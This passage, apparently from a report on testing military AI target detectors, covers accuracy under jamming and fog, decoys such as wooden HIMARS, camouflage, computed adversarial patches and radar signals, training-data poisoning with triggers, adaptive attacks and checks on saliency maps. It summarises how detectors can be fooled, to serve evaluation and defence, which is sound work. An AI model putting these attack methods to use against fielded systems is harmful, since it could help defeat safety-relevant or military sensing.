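The evidence should therefore include a curve of detection rate against each ratio, with the threshold and software version fixed, and a matching curve for false alarms that includes recordings with jamming but no target. It should also cover types of jamming and transmitters that were absent from the training data, and show how often the detector mislabels them as types it was trained on. Signals designed to fool a particular model need separate tests.

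### JointHRRP-Net

*JointHRRP-Net*, a Chinese study from May 2026 by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, comes closer to this standard than most. The team tried to identify aircraft from high-resolution range profiles, which show the strength of an aircraft's echo along the radar's line of sight. They started with simulated profiles of 12 aircraft and added random noise and one to four types of jamming to each test profile. Their network is designed to separate the target's part of the profile from the jamming's, then identify both the aircraft and the jamming types.

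| Test condition | Aircraft correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Average over the test set | 94% |
| SNR of −10 dB | about 80% |
| SNR above −5 dB | over 90% |
| SJR of −10 dB | close to 90% |
| SNR and SJR both −10 dB | about 76% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 8%. Accuracy fell as jamming grew stronger, but less than it did for the five other networks that Zhao and colleagues retrained on the same data. The best of those five averaged 86%. This is good evidence that the new design identifies these simulated aircraft better than the others do under these four types of jamming.

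The results are weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' explanation of the gain, which they attribute mainly to separating target from jamming before classification. When they removed the separation step, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.4%, still above every competitor. Removing the component that links distant parts of the profile reduced accuracy more, to 83.4%.

As with MSTAR, every profile contained exactly one target, so the results cover only classification. In the study, fewer "false alarms" means that the network wrongly named fewer jamming types. If a profile contained jamming but no aircraft, the standard version would still have to name one of the 12.

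The network was also trained and tested on the same four types of jamming. Zhao and colleagues point out that jamming waveforms tend to be more regular than aircraft echoes, which vary with viewing angle. The network may have learned those regularities, which would help explain why, at an SNR of −10 dB, the strongest jamming lowered accuracy only from about 80% to 76%. A fifth type of jamming might lower accuracy far more and would be the obvious next test.

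They did test unknown aircraft, by training the network on nine types and holding back three. With an added rejection rule, the network accepted 99.75% of the profiles of known aircraft. This is little evidence that it can reject unknown ones, since a network that accepted everything would also reach 100%. The area under the ROC curve was 90.5%. If both figures come from the same score, at least 9% of the unknown profiles must have passed as known aircraft at the threshold that gave 99.75%, and the share could be much higher.

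The study also includes measured profiles of three aircraft, with computer-generated jamming added. The new design was 96% accurate on these, but choosing among three aircraft is easier than choosing among 12. An older network, TACNN, scored 95.4% on the same data, although it had been 11.5 points behind on the simulated aircraft. The measured data provide little support for preferring the new design, because its lead was only about one point and came from one random seed.

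### Turning decibels into kilometres

An operator needs to know how far away the detector works. For an aircraft that carries its own jammer, the conversion is simple. The radar's pulse spreads out on the way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the received echo falls with the fourth power of range $R$. The jamming travels only one way and falls with the square. Their ratio therefore changes with $1/R^2$, which gives

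$$\text{SJR}(R) = \text{SJR}(R_0) + 20\log_{10}\frac{R_0}{R}$$

Halving the range improves the ratio by about 6 dB. The radar's own noise stays constant, so the SNR improves by about 12 dB.

This example uses an invented aircraft, with an SJR of −20 dB and an SNR of −10 dB at 80 km, and an invented accuracy curve for the detector.

| Range | SJR | SNR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km | −20 dB | −10 dB | 4% |
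| 40 km | −14 dB | 2 dB | 20% |
| 20 km | −8 dB | 14 dB | 60% |
| 10 km | −2 dB | 26 dB | 88% |
| 5 km | 4 dB | 38 dB | 97% |

Suppose the detector reaches 80% at −4 dB, which corresponds to a range of 12.7 km. An aircraft flying at 300 m/s covers that distance in 42 seconds. Software that reached 80% with 3 dB more jamming would do so at 17.9 km and give the crew 60 seconds. The extra 18 seconds could determine whether the crew has time to respond, even though a 3 dB gain looks small on a graph.

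The conversion also shows how much of an approach a test covers. The simulated JointHRRP-Net data ran from −10 to 0 dB SJR, which for this aircraft corresponds to distances from about 25 km down to 8 km. The results would not support any claim about longer ranges.

SJR also depends on the target's size. An aircraft that returns a tenth of the echo has an SJR 10 dB lower at every range, so it has to come to about a third of the distance to give the same ratio. A detector tested against a large airliner with a jammer may therefore look much better than it would against a small drone with the same jammer.

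A stand-off jammer stays at a distance while other aircraft attack, so the 6 dB rule does not apply to it. The jamming that the radar receives stays roughly constant as the attackers approach, and halving their range improves the signal-to-jamming ratio by about 12 dB. USAFA ECE points out that the jammer's signal also tends to enter through the radar's side lobes, the directions in which its antenna is less sensitive, so the strength of the jamming depends on where the antenna is pointing. Testers need to record the positions of both the target and the jammer.

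### Fog, smoke and blurred video

Camera detectors need similar curves, with visibility in place of SNR. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Visibility here is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. If it is 2 km, a vehicle at 500 m keeps 38% of its contrast and one at 1 km keeps 14%. A claim that a detector works in fog therefore means little without both a visibility and a range.

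Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, tested a small, fast detector on drone images of tanks, artillery, soldiers and other military objects. On greyscale images without fog, it found 67.1% of the objects, and 73.2% of its detections were correct. With light simulated fog and blur, the figures were 55.5% and 62.4%, which is not encouraging for such mild fog.

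Their main score, mean average precision, gave the opposite ranking, with 0.694 for the foggy images and 0.603 for the greyscale ones. That score combines results over many thresholds, but an operator works at one, so detection rate and precision at that threshold matter more.

Shuvo and colleagues trained a separate model for each condition, including one on foggy images, so their study cannot show how a detector trained without fog would perform in it. Their "thermal" images were ordinary photographs converted to grey and recoloured, so a cold tank with bright paint would look hot. A stronger test would be to train one detector on the conditions its users expect, freeze it, and then run it in real fog of increasing density.

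A detector's score on real infrared images can drop sharply when the images are corrupted. *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports that one version of an infrared detector scored 77.6 on clean images, 28.1 with random noise and 7.9 with snow. Another scored 82.2 on clean images and 42.5 with noise, so the choice of model helped, but none of the five versions compared scored above 15 with snow.

*SmokeSeer* (2025) explains that smoke from a fire scatters visible light strongly but barely affects long-wave infrared, except close to the fire, where the smoke is hot. A thermal camera can therefore see through smoke that blocks an ordinary camera's view. Armies also use smoke designed to block infrared, so this finding does not apply to all military smoke. A claim that a detector works in smoke should name the type of smoke and be supported by tests in that type.

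### What test ranges cannot reproduce

The most useful parts of these curves are often the hardest to measure in live tests. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's FY 2025 report, lists what American ranges lack. They need more transmitters, and more kinds of them, to represent an enemy's radars and jammers with realistic signal density and congestion. They also have far less airspace than modern weapons and sensors need, and too few stand-ins for enemy vehicles with realistic radar reflection, coatings and camouflage.

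Some of these gaps affect the measurements. DOT&E wants mobile receivers to record what each radar and jammer actually transmitted during a test. Without such records, testers may know that a detector missed a target but not the SJR at the time, so they cannot plot the result against SJR.

The shortage of validated threat models is especially serious for detectors that identify radio signals. DOT&E reports that recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models available for operational tests, both validated by the intelligence community. If a hypothetical detector listed 50 transmitter types, testers could learn very little from two models about its performance on the other 48 or on a transmitter missing from the list.

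DOT&E was asking for money in this chapter, so it had a reason to emphasise shortages. Still, it admits that rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, high-fidelity models of them, so simulation may not fill the gaps either.

A supplier should label every point on a performance curve to show whether it comes from live data, simulated data, or measured clutter with artificial targets or jamming added. If all the points below −5 dB are simulated, the buyer can see that the claim about performance under strong jamming depends on the simulator.

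## Testing against decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns

Unlike fog, an enemy can look for a detector's weaknesses and exploit them. Suppose a detector finds 95% of launchers in each of nine appearances and 20% in a tenth. If all ten appearances are equally common, it finds 87.5% of launchers on average. An enemy who discovers the weakness will try to give every launcher the tenth appearance, and if that succeeds, the detector will find only 20% of them.

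If $w_i$ is the share of targets with appearance $i$ and $P_i$ the detection rate for that appearance, the overall rate is

$$P_D=\sum_i w_iP_i \ \ge\ \min_i P_i$$

The overall detection rate is an average of the rates under different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Weather affects those weights without regard to the detector, but an enemy can choose conditions that push the overall rate towards the lowest of the individual rates. Limited supplies may restrict how far it falls. With paint for only 60% of its launchers, for example, the enemy could bring the rate down to 50% but no lower. The average is still a fair estimate against an enemy who knows nothing about the detector. How much lower a rate to plan for depends on what the enemy can learn about the detector and what supplies it can obtain.

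### Decoys

A decoy copies the features that a detector or a person uses to recognise a target. It only has to copy the features that the sensor can pick up, so painted wood may be enough against a distant camera even though it gives off no engine heat and reflects radar poorly.

The best-known recent case is Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. In 2022 a senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles after a few weeks in the field, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) reports the same number in the first week alone, and gives estimates of $1 million to $6.5 million per missile, or $10 million to $65 million for ten.

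The number comes from one unnamed official on one side of the war, but other evidence supports it. According to Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones*, an American diplomat said Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, while the Pentagon said all 16 were still working. George Barros, a military researcher quoted in the Press Herald, thought Russian forces might be overstating their results after hitting decoys. They might also simply have been exaggerating.

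Patriot air defence systems provide a second case. Two US air defence officers report in Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* that Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The officers take this as proof that decoys work. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody has published the number of surviving batteries, and some of the Russian claims may be propaganda or may count a single launcher as a system.

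The accounts in both cases describe drone crews and analysts looking at video, so they don't measure how decoys affect an AI detector. A detector given the same video would have no extra information about the object, but it might use different details, so it could do better or worse than the crew.

The Patriot case is still useful for designing a test. According to the two officers, jamming and air defences push both sides towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, so a decoy can be cruder and still pass as real. Ukrainian teams also move the decoys and tend to them after a strike, so a detector that looks for signs of activity would find some. Radio silence doesn't give a decoy away, because real Patriot crews also keep their radars off as much as they can. A test with a clean, close-up image of an abandoned dummy would be much too easy.

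Testers should report the share of decoys that the detector labels as real, at each distance. Call it $P_{\text{decoy}}$. With $N_T$ targets, $N_D$ decoys and no other false alarms,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{N_TP_D}{N_TP_D+N_DP_{\text{decoy}}}$$

Suppose a detector reports 95% of 10 launchers and 70% of 40 decoys as launchers. Its precision is 25%. After the developer retrains it to reject more doubtful objects, it reports 75% of the launchers and 20% of the decoys. Precision rises to 48%, but the detector misses 2.5 launchers on average instead of 0.5. A supplier who advertises decoy rejection should therefore report how many more real targets the detector misses as a result. Since the enemy decides how many decoys to build, precision measured against 40 decoys is also a poor guide to precision against 400.

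Testers should also record how long the whole system takes to reject each decoy. If an analyst needs an hour to recognise one, that hour is lost, and the real unit may have moved.

### Camouflage and altered appearance

Camouflage removes or covers the features that give a target away. The 1993 Lincoln Laboratory system found all of the uncovered vehicles in its test and 70% of the camouflaged ones. The 70% figure matters more, because armies should expect enemies to camouflage their vehicles.

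An enemy can also change how a vehicle looks on radar by adding a corner reflector, a metal shape that sends radar waves straight back. A reflector about a foot wide can appear brighter than a vehicle. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) simulated this effect in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND research institute. They trained a detector on MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes, then added computed reflections and measured the detector's mean average precision.

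| Reflectors | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Scattered at random in the scene | 57% |
| On the vehicles | 32% |
| On the vehicles, after retraining with them | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, because the defender can retrain the detector and a bright spot attracts attention anyway. The second reason seems stronger. The detector was retrained to handle only one size of reflector in one position, and they did not test larger ones, which they expected could hide a vehicle completely. The 56% also does not show how well the retrained detector performs on ordinary scenes. The detector's starting score was only 57%, so a better detector might behave differently.

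Retraining also takes time. An army that meets a new kind of camouflage keeps using the old detector until someone notices the misses, collects examples and issues an update, and the 32% applies until then.

### Patterns computed to mislead a model

An adversarial pattern is a change to the input that someone has calculated to make a model fail. In general terms, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

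$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $y$ the right answer and $L$ a measure of error. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker is able to make. In a digital attack it might allow a tiny change to every pixel. In a physical one it might allow only a printed patch, and the attacker has no control over what the camera does to it.

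An attacker with a copy of the model can use it to design the pattern (a white-box attack). Without a copy, the attacker designs the pattern on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one (a black-box attack). Zhang and colleagues measured how much access to the model matters, using a small image classifier and a public set of photographs in ten classes.

| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
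|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The complete model | 8% |

Guessing would give 10%, so keeping everything secret saved only ten points. That is a weak defence, although it would make more work for the attacker. The experiment was entirely digital and changed whole images, so it does not indicate what happens to a vehicle in a field.

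**Overhead imagery.** In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial patches digitally, then physically. They computed the patches against four versions of a standard object detector and, for the digital tests, inserted them into overhead images. The table shows two of the versions, one trained on cars and one on a single class, the Humvee. Each cell gives mean average precision, then mean average recall.

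| Image | Car detector | Humvee detector |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Large random patch | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Large computed patch | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The car detector stopped finding cars, though a random patch had already done some of the damage by covering part of the picture. The Humvee detector's precision collapsed too, but its recall hardly moved. It still put a box around most of the Humvees and added a great many false ones. That patch behaved like a crowd of decoys, and anyone who read only the precision score might think that it had made the vehicle disappear. (The recall score counts up to 100 boxes per image whatever their confidence, so a strict threshold might still have hidden some of the Humvees.)

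Hartnett and colleagues ran the physical trial in the California desert. They printed patches, some of them four feet square, fixed them to the roof of a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches did produce false detections, so printing alone did not explain the failure. Digital patches inserted into the desert footage also worked.

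They suspect scale was the main cause. In the satellite images used to compute one of the patches, each pixel covers 30 cm, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to 48 m on the ground. The printed version was 1.2 m wide, about forty times smaller. In a separate digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size was enough to cancel its effect.

Zhang and colleagues, who appear to describe the same trial, report slightly more success. The patches made the software detect the Jeep as two objects at about 100 feet, but had no effect above that height. The two accounts may use different definitions of success, which is a good reason to settle the definition before filming.

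Both accounts are evidence that a small printed patch is unlikely to hide a vehicle from a high-flying camera, but they are weaker evidence about patches in general. The team tried one type of attack with modest computing power, judged some of the results by eye, and never built a patch at the size it had computed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a useful patch might have to be as large as a football field, which would limit its use to fixed sites.

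They also calculate that, even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a detector watching video would still identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This is correct as an average at 30 frames a second, but neighbouring frames are not independent, so the detections could come in a burst when the drone passes through one favourable angle, followed by several minutes without any. A tester should therefore also report the longest gap between detections.

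**Radar signals.** Against radar, an attacker transmits an altered signal instead of printing a pattern. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from China's National University of Defense Technology, tested whether a small change to a jamming signal could make a neural network misclassify the type of jamming. A "cognitive" radar might use that classification to choose its countermeasure, so an error could lead it to choose the wrong one. The study did not test target detection.

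One study simulated ten types of jamming and trained nine networks, each at least 98% accurate on unaltered signals. It used a new method to compute signal changes that would fool one network, then tested them on the other eight, for 72 pairings in all. No change could exceed 5% of the signal's maximum amplitude. On average, 67.0% of the altered signals fooled a network other than the one they were designed against, compared with 56.7% for the best of eight older methods. When the two networks came from different families, the new method's rate ranged from 43% to 77%.

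Xing and colleagues also simulated delays, phase shifts and noise on the way to the radar. The altered signals still fooled the network after every delay and phase shift. However, the team seems to have started with 256 signals that already fooled it, and had designed the attack to withstand the same kinds of distortion. In one example, the false targets kept their full strength after the radar's matched filter, but the background noise rose by 5.8 dB, to almost four times its previous power. The team considers this increase tolerable for a CFAR detector, though it might help a receiver that monitors noise levels detect the attack.

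The researchers acknowledge that their method, which took about 0.8 seconds per signal, is too slow for a radar that reacts in microseconds, and that they left out Doppler effects and terrain reflections. They also transmitted no signals over the air. The results are good evidence that such networks share weaknesses, and a reason to test a real receiver, but they are not evidence that anyone can deceive a fielded radar this way.

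### Poisoned training data

Unlike the attacks above, data poisoning happens before the detector is in use. Someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Ordinary tests have a good chance of finding general damage, but they can miss damage that depends on a trigger. For example, a detector that finds 95% of trucks may have learned to ignore any truck with a certain marking. If no truck in the independent test set has that marking, the detector will still score 95%.

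Poisoning can also happen by accident. Suppose an army strikes a wooden launcher, mistakenly labels the video as showing a real one and adds it to the training data. The next version of the detector then learns to classify wooden launchers as real ones. The overclaiming in Ukraine suggests how easily this could happen, although there is no public evidence that it has.

Performance tests alone are therefore poor protection. Testers also need to know where the training data came from and who could change it. They should compare versions of the detector trained with and without any doubtful source. A radar that learns during combat, like the one described in PLA Daily, would need these checks after every update.

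### Why a defence can pass today and fail tomorrow

A developer who learns of an attack can usually defend against it. The common mistake is then to run the old attack again, see it fail and declare the detector robust. If $\delta_{\text{old}}$ is the old attack, all the new result shows is that

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}P_D(\delta)\ \le\ P_D(\delta_{\text{old}})$$

A detector's performance against the worst possible attack can be no better than its performance against the attack just tested, and may be much worse. The tested attack found weak points by searching the model in a particular way. Many defences block that search but leave the weak points in place. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and looks for a method that works despite it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences and got past six completely and a seventh in part.

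The radar study illustrates how much the choice of attack affects test results. The eight older methods fooled unfamiliar networks between 30% and 57% of the time, so a supplier who tested with the weakest could say that the networks resisted 70% of attacks. The same networks resisted 33% of attacks made with the newest method.

Defences can also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that scrambling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective, but it lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 20%. They also considered dividing the training data among three models and keeping two in reserve in case the enemy stole the first. Each model then had less training data, and accuracy under a black-box attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. They did not examine what happens once the attacker learns about the defences, which they left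 to later work.

Adaptive attacks do not always succeed. Hartnett and colleagues tried making some patches less sensitive to size, but this did not help. The people attempting these attacks should still have an incentive to succeed, so they should usually not be the people who built the defence.

### Designing and reporting the test

A sound test starts with a written description of what the enemy knows, what it can change, and how much time and money it has. Without limits on the changes, the test is meaningless, because parking a tank in a shed would count as defeating the detector. The testers then look for the worst result they can find within those limits, with full access to the defence if the assumed enemy might obtain it.

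| Assumed enemy | Permitted changes | Average detection rate | Worst detection rate found | Most convincing decoy: share reported as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that a detector is in use | Standard nets and paint; simple decoys | 90% | 78% | 35% |
| Has captured a detector and can try things on it | The same materials, arranged freely | 84% | 41% | 60% |
| Has the complete model | The same, plus printed panels up to 2 m wide | 80% | 25% | 70% |

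The worst result needs a second round of trials, because chance alone can produce a low score. Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets in each of ten appearances, and the testers run 20 trials on each. There is a 54% chance that at least one appearance will score 85% or lower. Retesting the worst appearance with fresh trials would correct for this.

Testing can also overstate a detector's reliability, because the worst appearance the testers found may not be the worst that exists. Nobody can put a confidence level on an attack that no one has thought of. Testers should at least report how many appearances they tried, for how long, and with what access.

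If the detector combines several sensors, the testers should attack the combined output. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors, which is reasonable because a printed patch that fools a camera will not fool a radar. Their example of what can go wrong is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, but in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded her previous track each time. An enemy might be able to defeat such a system by keeping a vehicle's label changing, without hiding the vehicle.

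The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires some of this testing. Live-fire tests, which examine whether a system can survive and do its job under attack, must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Evasion means deceiving the system into a wrong output, and interrogation means querying it for information. Testers must also consider the data, the model and the sensors as possible points of attack. Test plans, including those for operational tests, must account for malicious or accidental data poisoning.

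The manual leaves testers to choose the strength of attack and the pass mark, and does not require the attackers to adapt to the defence. A programme office could therefore run one old attack, record the result and claim that it had tested evasion. It would be useful to ask that office who chose the attack and whether they knew how the defence worked. The manual's glossary also defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI, whereas security specialists normally use the word to mean stealing a model or its training data.

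### Do cheap decoys matter more than computed patterns?

Zhang and colleagues argue that computed attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies, because the enemy usually has cheaper and better options. The survey *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that an attacker who has already broken into the network will often find an ordinary cyberattack on the AI more practical than a mathematical one.

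RAND researchers tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted audio. It named the right person in 82% of Mandarin recordings. A sophisticated computed attack reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification, but adding static requires no special skill.

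The RAND study covered only attempts to hide things and left decoys to later research, so it provides no evidence about which kind of false target works best. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention a newer audio attack that worked 70% to 100% of the time over the air, though in quiet laboratory conditions. Unlike a wooden launcher, a computed pattern may work on every copy of a detector and look harmless to a person. Other software may still detect it, however, and IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* examines whether a defender could find the patches this way.

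For a camera detector whose reports go to an analyst, most of the test budget should probably go to cheap methods such as decoys and nets, which are already on the battlefield and can fool the analyst too. Adversarial patterns deserve a larger share when the detector works on radio signals, when the enemy could get a copy of it, or when nobody looks at the image before a weapon acts on it, because a pattern that fools only the machine is then enough.

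## Checking explanations and confidence scores

A detector can attach a confidence score to each report, and sometimes a picture highlighting the feature that seems to explain it. Both can look convincing when the report is wrong. Testers have to check whether the highlighted feature caused the report, and count how often reports with a given score are right.

### Four forms of explanation

The most common form of explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image by how much they influenced the output. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what such maps are for. It distinguishes the question "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?". A heat map that highlights the hull might explain why a detector reported a tank, but an operator who has to tell a tank from a self-propelled howitzer needs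 to know why the detector chose "tank" over "howitzer".

Another form of explanation shows similar training examples, or the examples that most influenced the answer. Users preferred this form for images, audio and other sensor data, according to DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary of joint British and American defence research. That is a reason to offer examples, but people may also like an explanation that misrepresents how the detector reached its answer. For example, a training image can look very similar to the new one but have had little effect on the answer.

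A detector's explanation can also use named parts or physical features, such as a long barrel or a row of bright points. Concept activation estimates how strongly the score for a class depends on a feature that the tester has defined, so it cannot reveal features that the tester has not defined.

Engineers can also build a model that people can read directly, like the 1993 Lincoln Laboratory discriminator. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) is a recent attempt to make deep learning on radar images readable. A buyer should ask which stages are readable, because a simple final rule explains little if an opaque network supplies its inputs.

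### Computing a heat map

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes a method called D-RISE that needs no access to the inside of the detector, so a tester can use it on a supplier's sealed software. It works like this:

1. Choose one detection to explain, such as a box labelled "tank".
2. Create many random masks, each hiding part of the image. The researchers mostly used 5,000 masks on a 16 × 16 grid, with each cell having a 50% chance of staying visible.
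3. Run the detector on every masked image. For mask $M_i$, record a weight $w_i$ for how closely the best-matching detection resembles the original in position and class.
4. Add up the masks, multiplied by their weights:

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

Parts of the image that were visible when the detector still found the tank get high values. An invented example with three regions and four masks shows the arithmetic.

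| Visible regions | Weight |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and shadow | 0.8 |
| Vehicle and grass | 0.9 |
| Shadow and grass | 0.5 |
| None | 0 |

The vehicle scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, the grass 1.4 and the shadow 1.3, so the map would show the vehicle as the hottest region. The third row should worry a tester despite this reassuring map, because the detector still partly recognised a tank after the mask had hidden it.

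With 5,000 masks, the method took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 seconds for another, on a graphics card of the time. That speed is acceptable for an investigation but too slow for most crews. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, is much faster because it computes the map from the outputs of a late network layer, weighted by their effect on the score for one class.

Radar papers often present such maps as evidence in themselves. The "qualitative explainability test" in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) consists of showing and discussing Grad-CAM maps for sample MSTAR images. *SARES-DEIM* (2026), on finding ships in radar images, prints heat maps under the detections as a visual counterpart to its accuracy results. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) criticises existing maps for covering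 the target incompletely and losing detail. But a map that covers the whole target, such as a tank, is still wrong if the network relied on the grass around it.

A map that extends beyond the vehicle may also correctly show what the network used. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) reports that shadows and spots of interference influence the output of networks trained on MSTAR. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a map is faithful just by looking at it. Researchers have developed three kinds of test that can at least expose an unfaithful map.

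### Removing the highlighted region

If a region drove the model's output, removing it should change that output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used this idea to evaluate heat maps automatically. Its deletion test removes pixels from hottest to coldest and records how fast the model's score falls. Its insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the hottest pixels first.

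For a detector, the box matters as well as the label. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, gives a measure that combines them:

$$D=\frac{\text{IoU}\times C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ and $C'$ are the detector's confidence before and after the removal, and IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose that removing the map's top-ranked tenth of pixels lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.45 and leaves an IoU of 0.8. Then $D = 0.8 \times 0.45/0.90 = 0.40$. If removing a random tenth gives $D = 0.85$, the map has identified pixels that influence the detector, but if it also gives 0.40, the map is no better than chance.

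*EIVE* (2026) applied deletion and insertion tests to recent transformer-based detectors, using everyday photographs, street scenes and low-light images. Its new explanation method did better than the alternatives for most detectors, judged by both confidence and box overlap. These are the right measures, but the developers tested their own method and used no radar images.

Deletion has a serious weakness. A tank with a grey block over it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall simply because the image is strange. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two attempts to fix this. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images, so that a lower score reflects the importance of what was removed rather than the strangeness of the image, but the model being tested is then no longer the one for sale. ROAD instead fills the gap with plausible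 values. Its developers also found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, as a tank-shaped hole would.

The details of the removal can change the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the size of the removed pieces, the values that replace them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one. In radar images, a region filled with zeros can also look like a radar shadow. Testers should probably fill the gap with clutter from the same scene, try at least one other filling, and choose both before they see any results.

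*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of software that spots AI-made pictures, sets a sensible test for these maps. A map passes only if deleting its hottest region changes the score more than deleting a region chosen by the best trivial rule, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The trivial rules are random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges in the picture. On MSTAR, the blob would be hard to beat because the vehicle is always in the centre. A map that beats only random deletion there may contain no information about the network.

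One test is not enough, even with good controls. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, examined the measures used in such tests. According to Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, it found measures of faithfulness statistically unreliable.

### Randomising the weights

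A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If a tester replaces them with random numbers and the heat map hardly changes, the map cannot be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor its training data. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

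Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of these failures might come from the experimental tasks. If every image contains one obvious object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it. Testers can reduce this problem by using scenes with several objects.

Padmanabhan and colleagues extended the test to three object detectors, each with four methods of making heat maps. They compared the maps before and after randomising the detector's weights and scored each combination of detector and method. A higher score meant that randomisation changed the map more.

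| Detector | Guided backpropagation | The same, smoothed | Integrated gradients | The same, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The choice of detector made more difference than the choice of heat-map method. A supplier therefore can't show that its heat maps work by citing a paper that tested the same method on another network. The scores are based on judging only 15 detections by eye, so small differences mean little. The researchers also found that sensitivity varied between classes, and they recommend checking each class.

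An explanation method should pass the randomisation test, but passing proves fairly little. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes a network that cannot use one part of the image. Grad-CAM, which passes the test, highlighted pixels there anyway. Another quick check is to generate a map for a wrong label and compare it with the map for the right one. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) cites an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost identical on the same photograph of a dog.

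### Planting a false cue

The third kind of test most directly checks whether an explanation would expose a bad detector. The tester adds an irrelevant mark to the training images of one class, trains a model that relies on the mark, and sees whether the explanation reveals it. The tester also needs a second model that did not learn the mark. If the explanation method highlights the mark in both models, it is picking out a conspicuous feature rather than showing what each model relies on.

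Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with photographs of cats and dogs. One group of networks trained on images in which a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. A second group trained with the watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, which made it useless as a clue, and a third trained on images without it. The first group did use the watermark, as its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 on images like those in its training set to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

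The heat maps barely reflected this difference. A watermarked area received roughly twice the average heat of the image in all three groups and with all five methods. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that heat, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a clue or noise during training explained 2% to 3%. When the researchers reversed the numbers that stand for light and dark, without changing the picture, three of the five methods mostly gave the watermark less heat than the same area without it.

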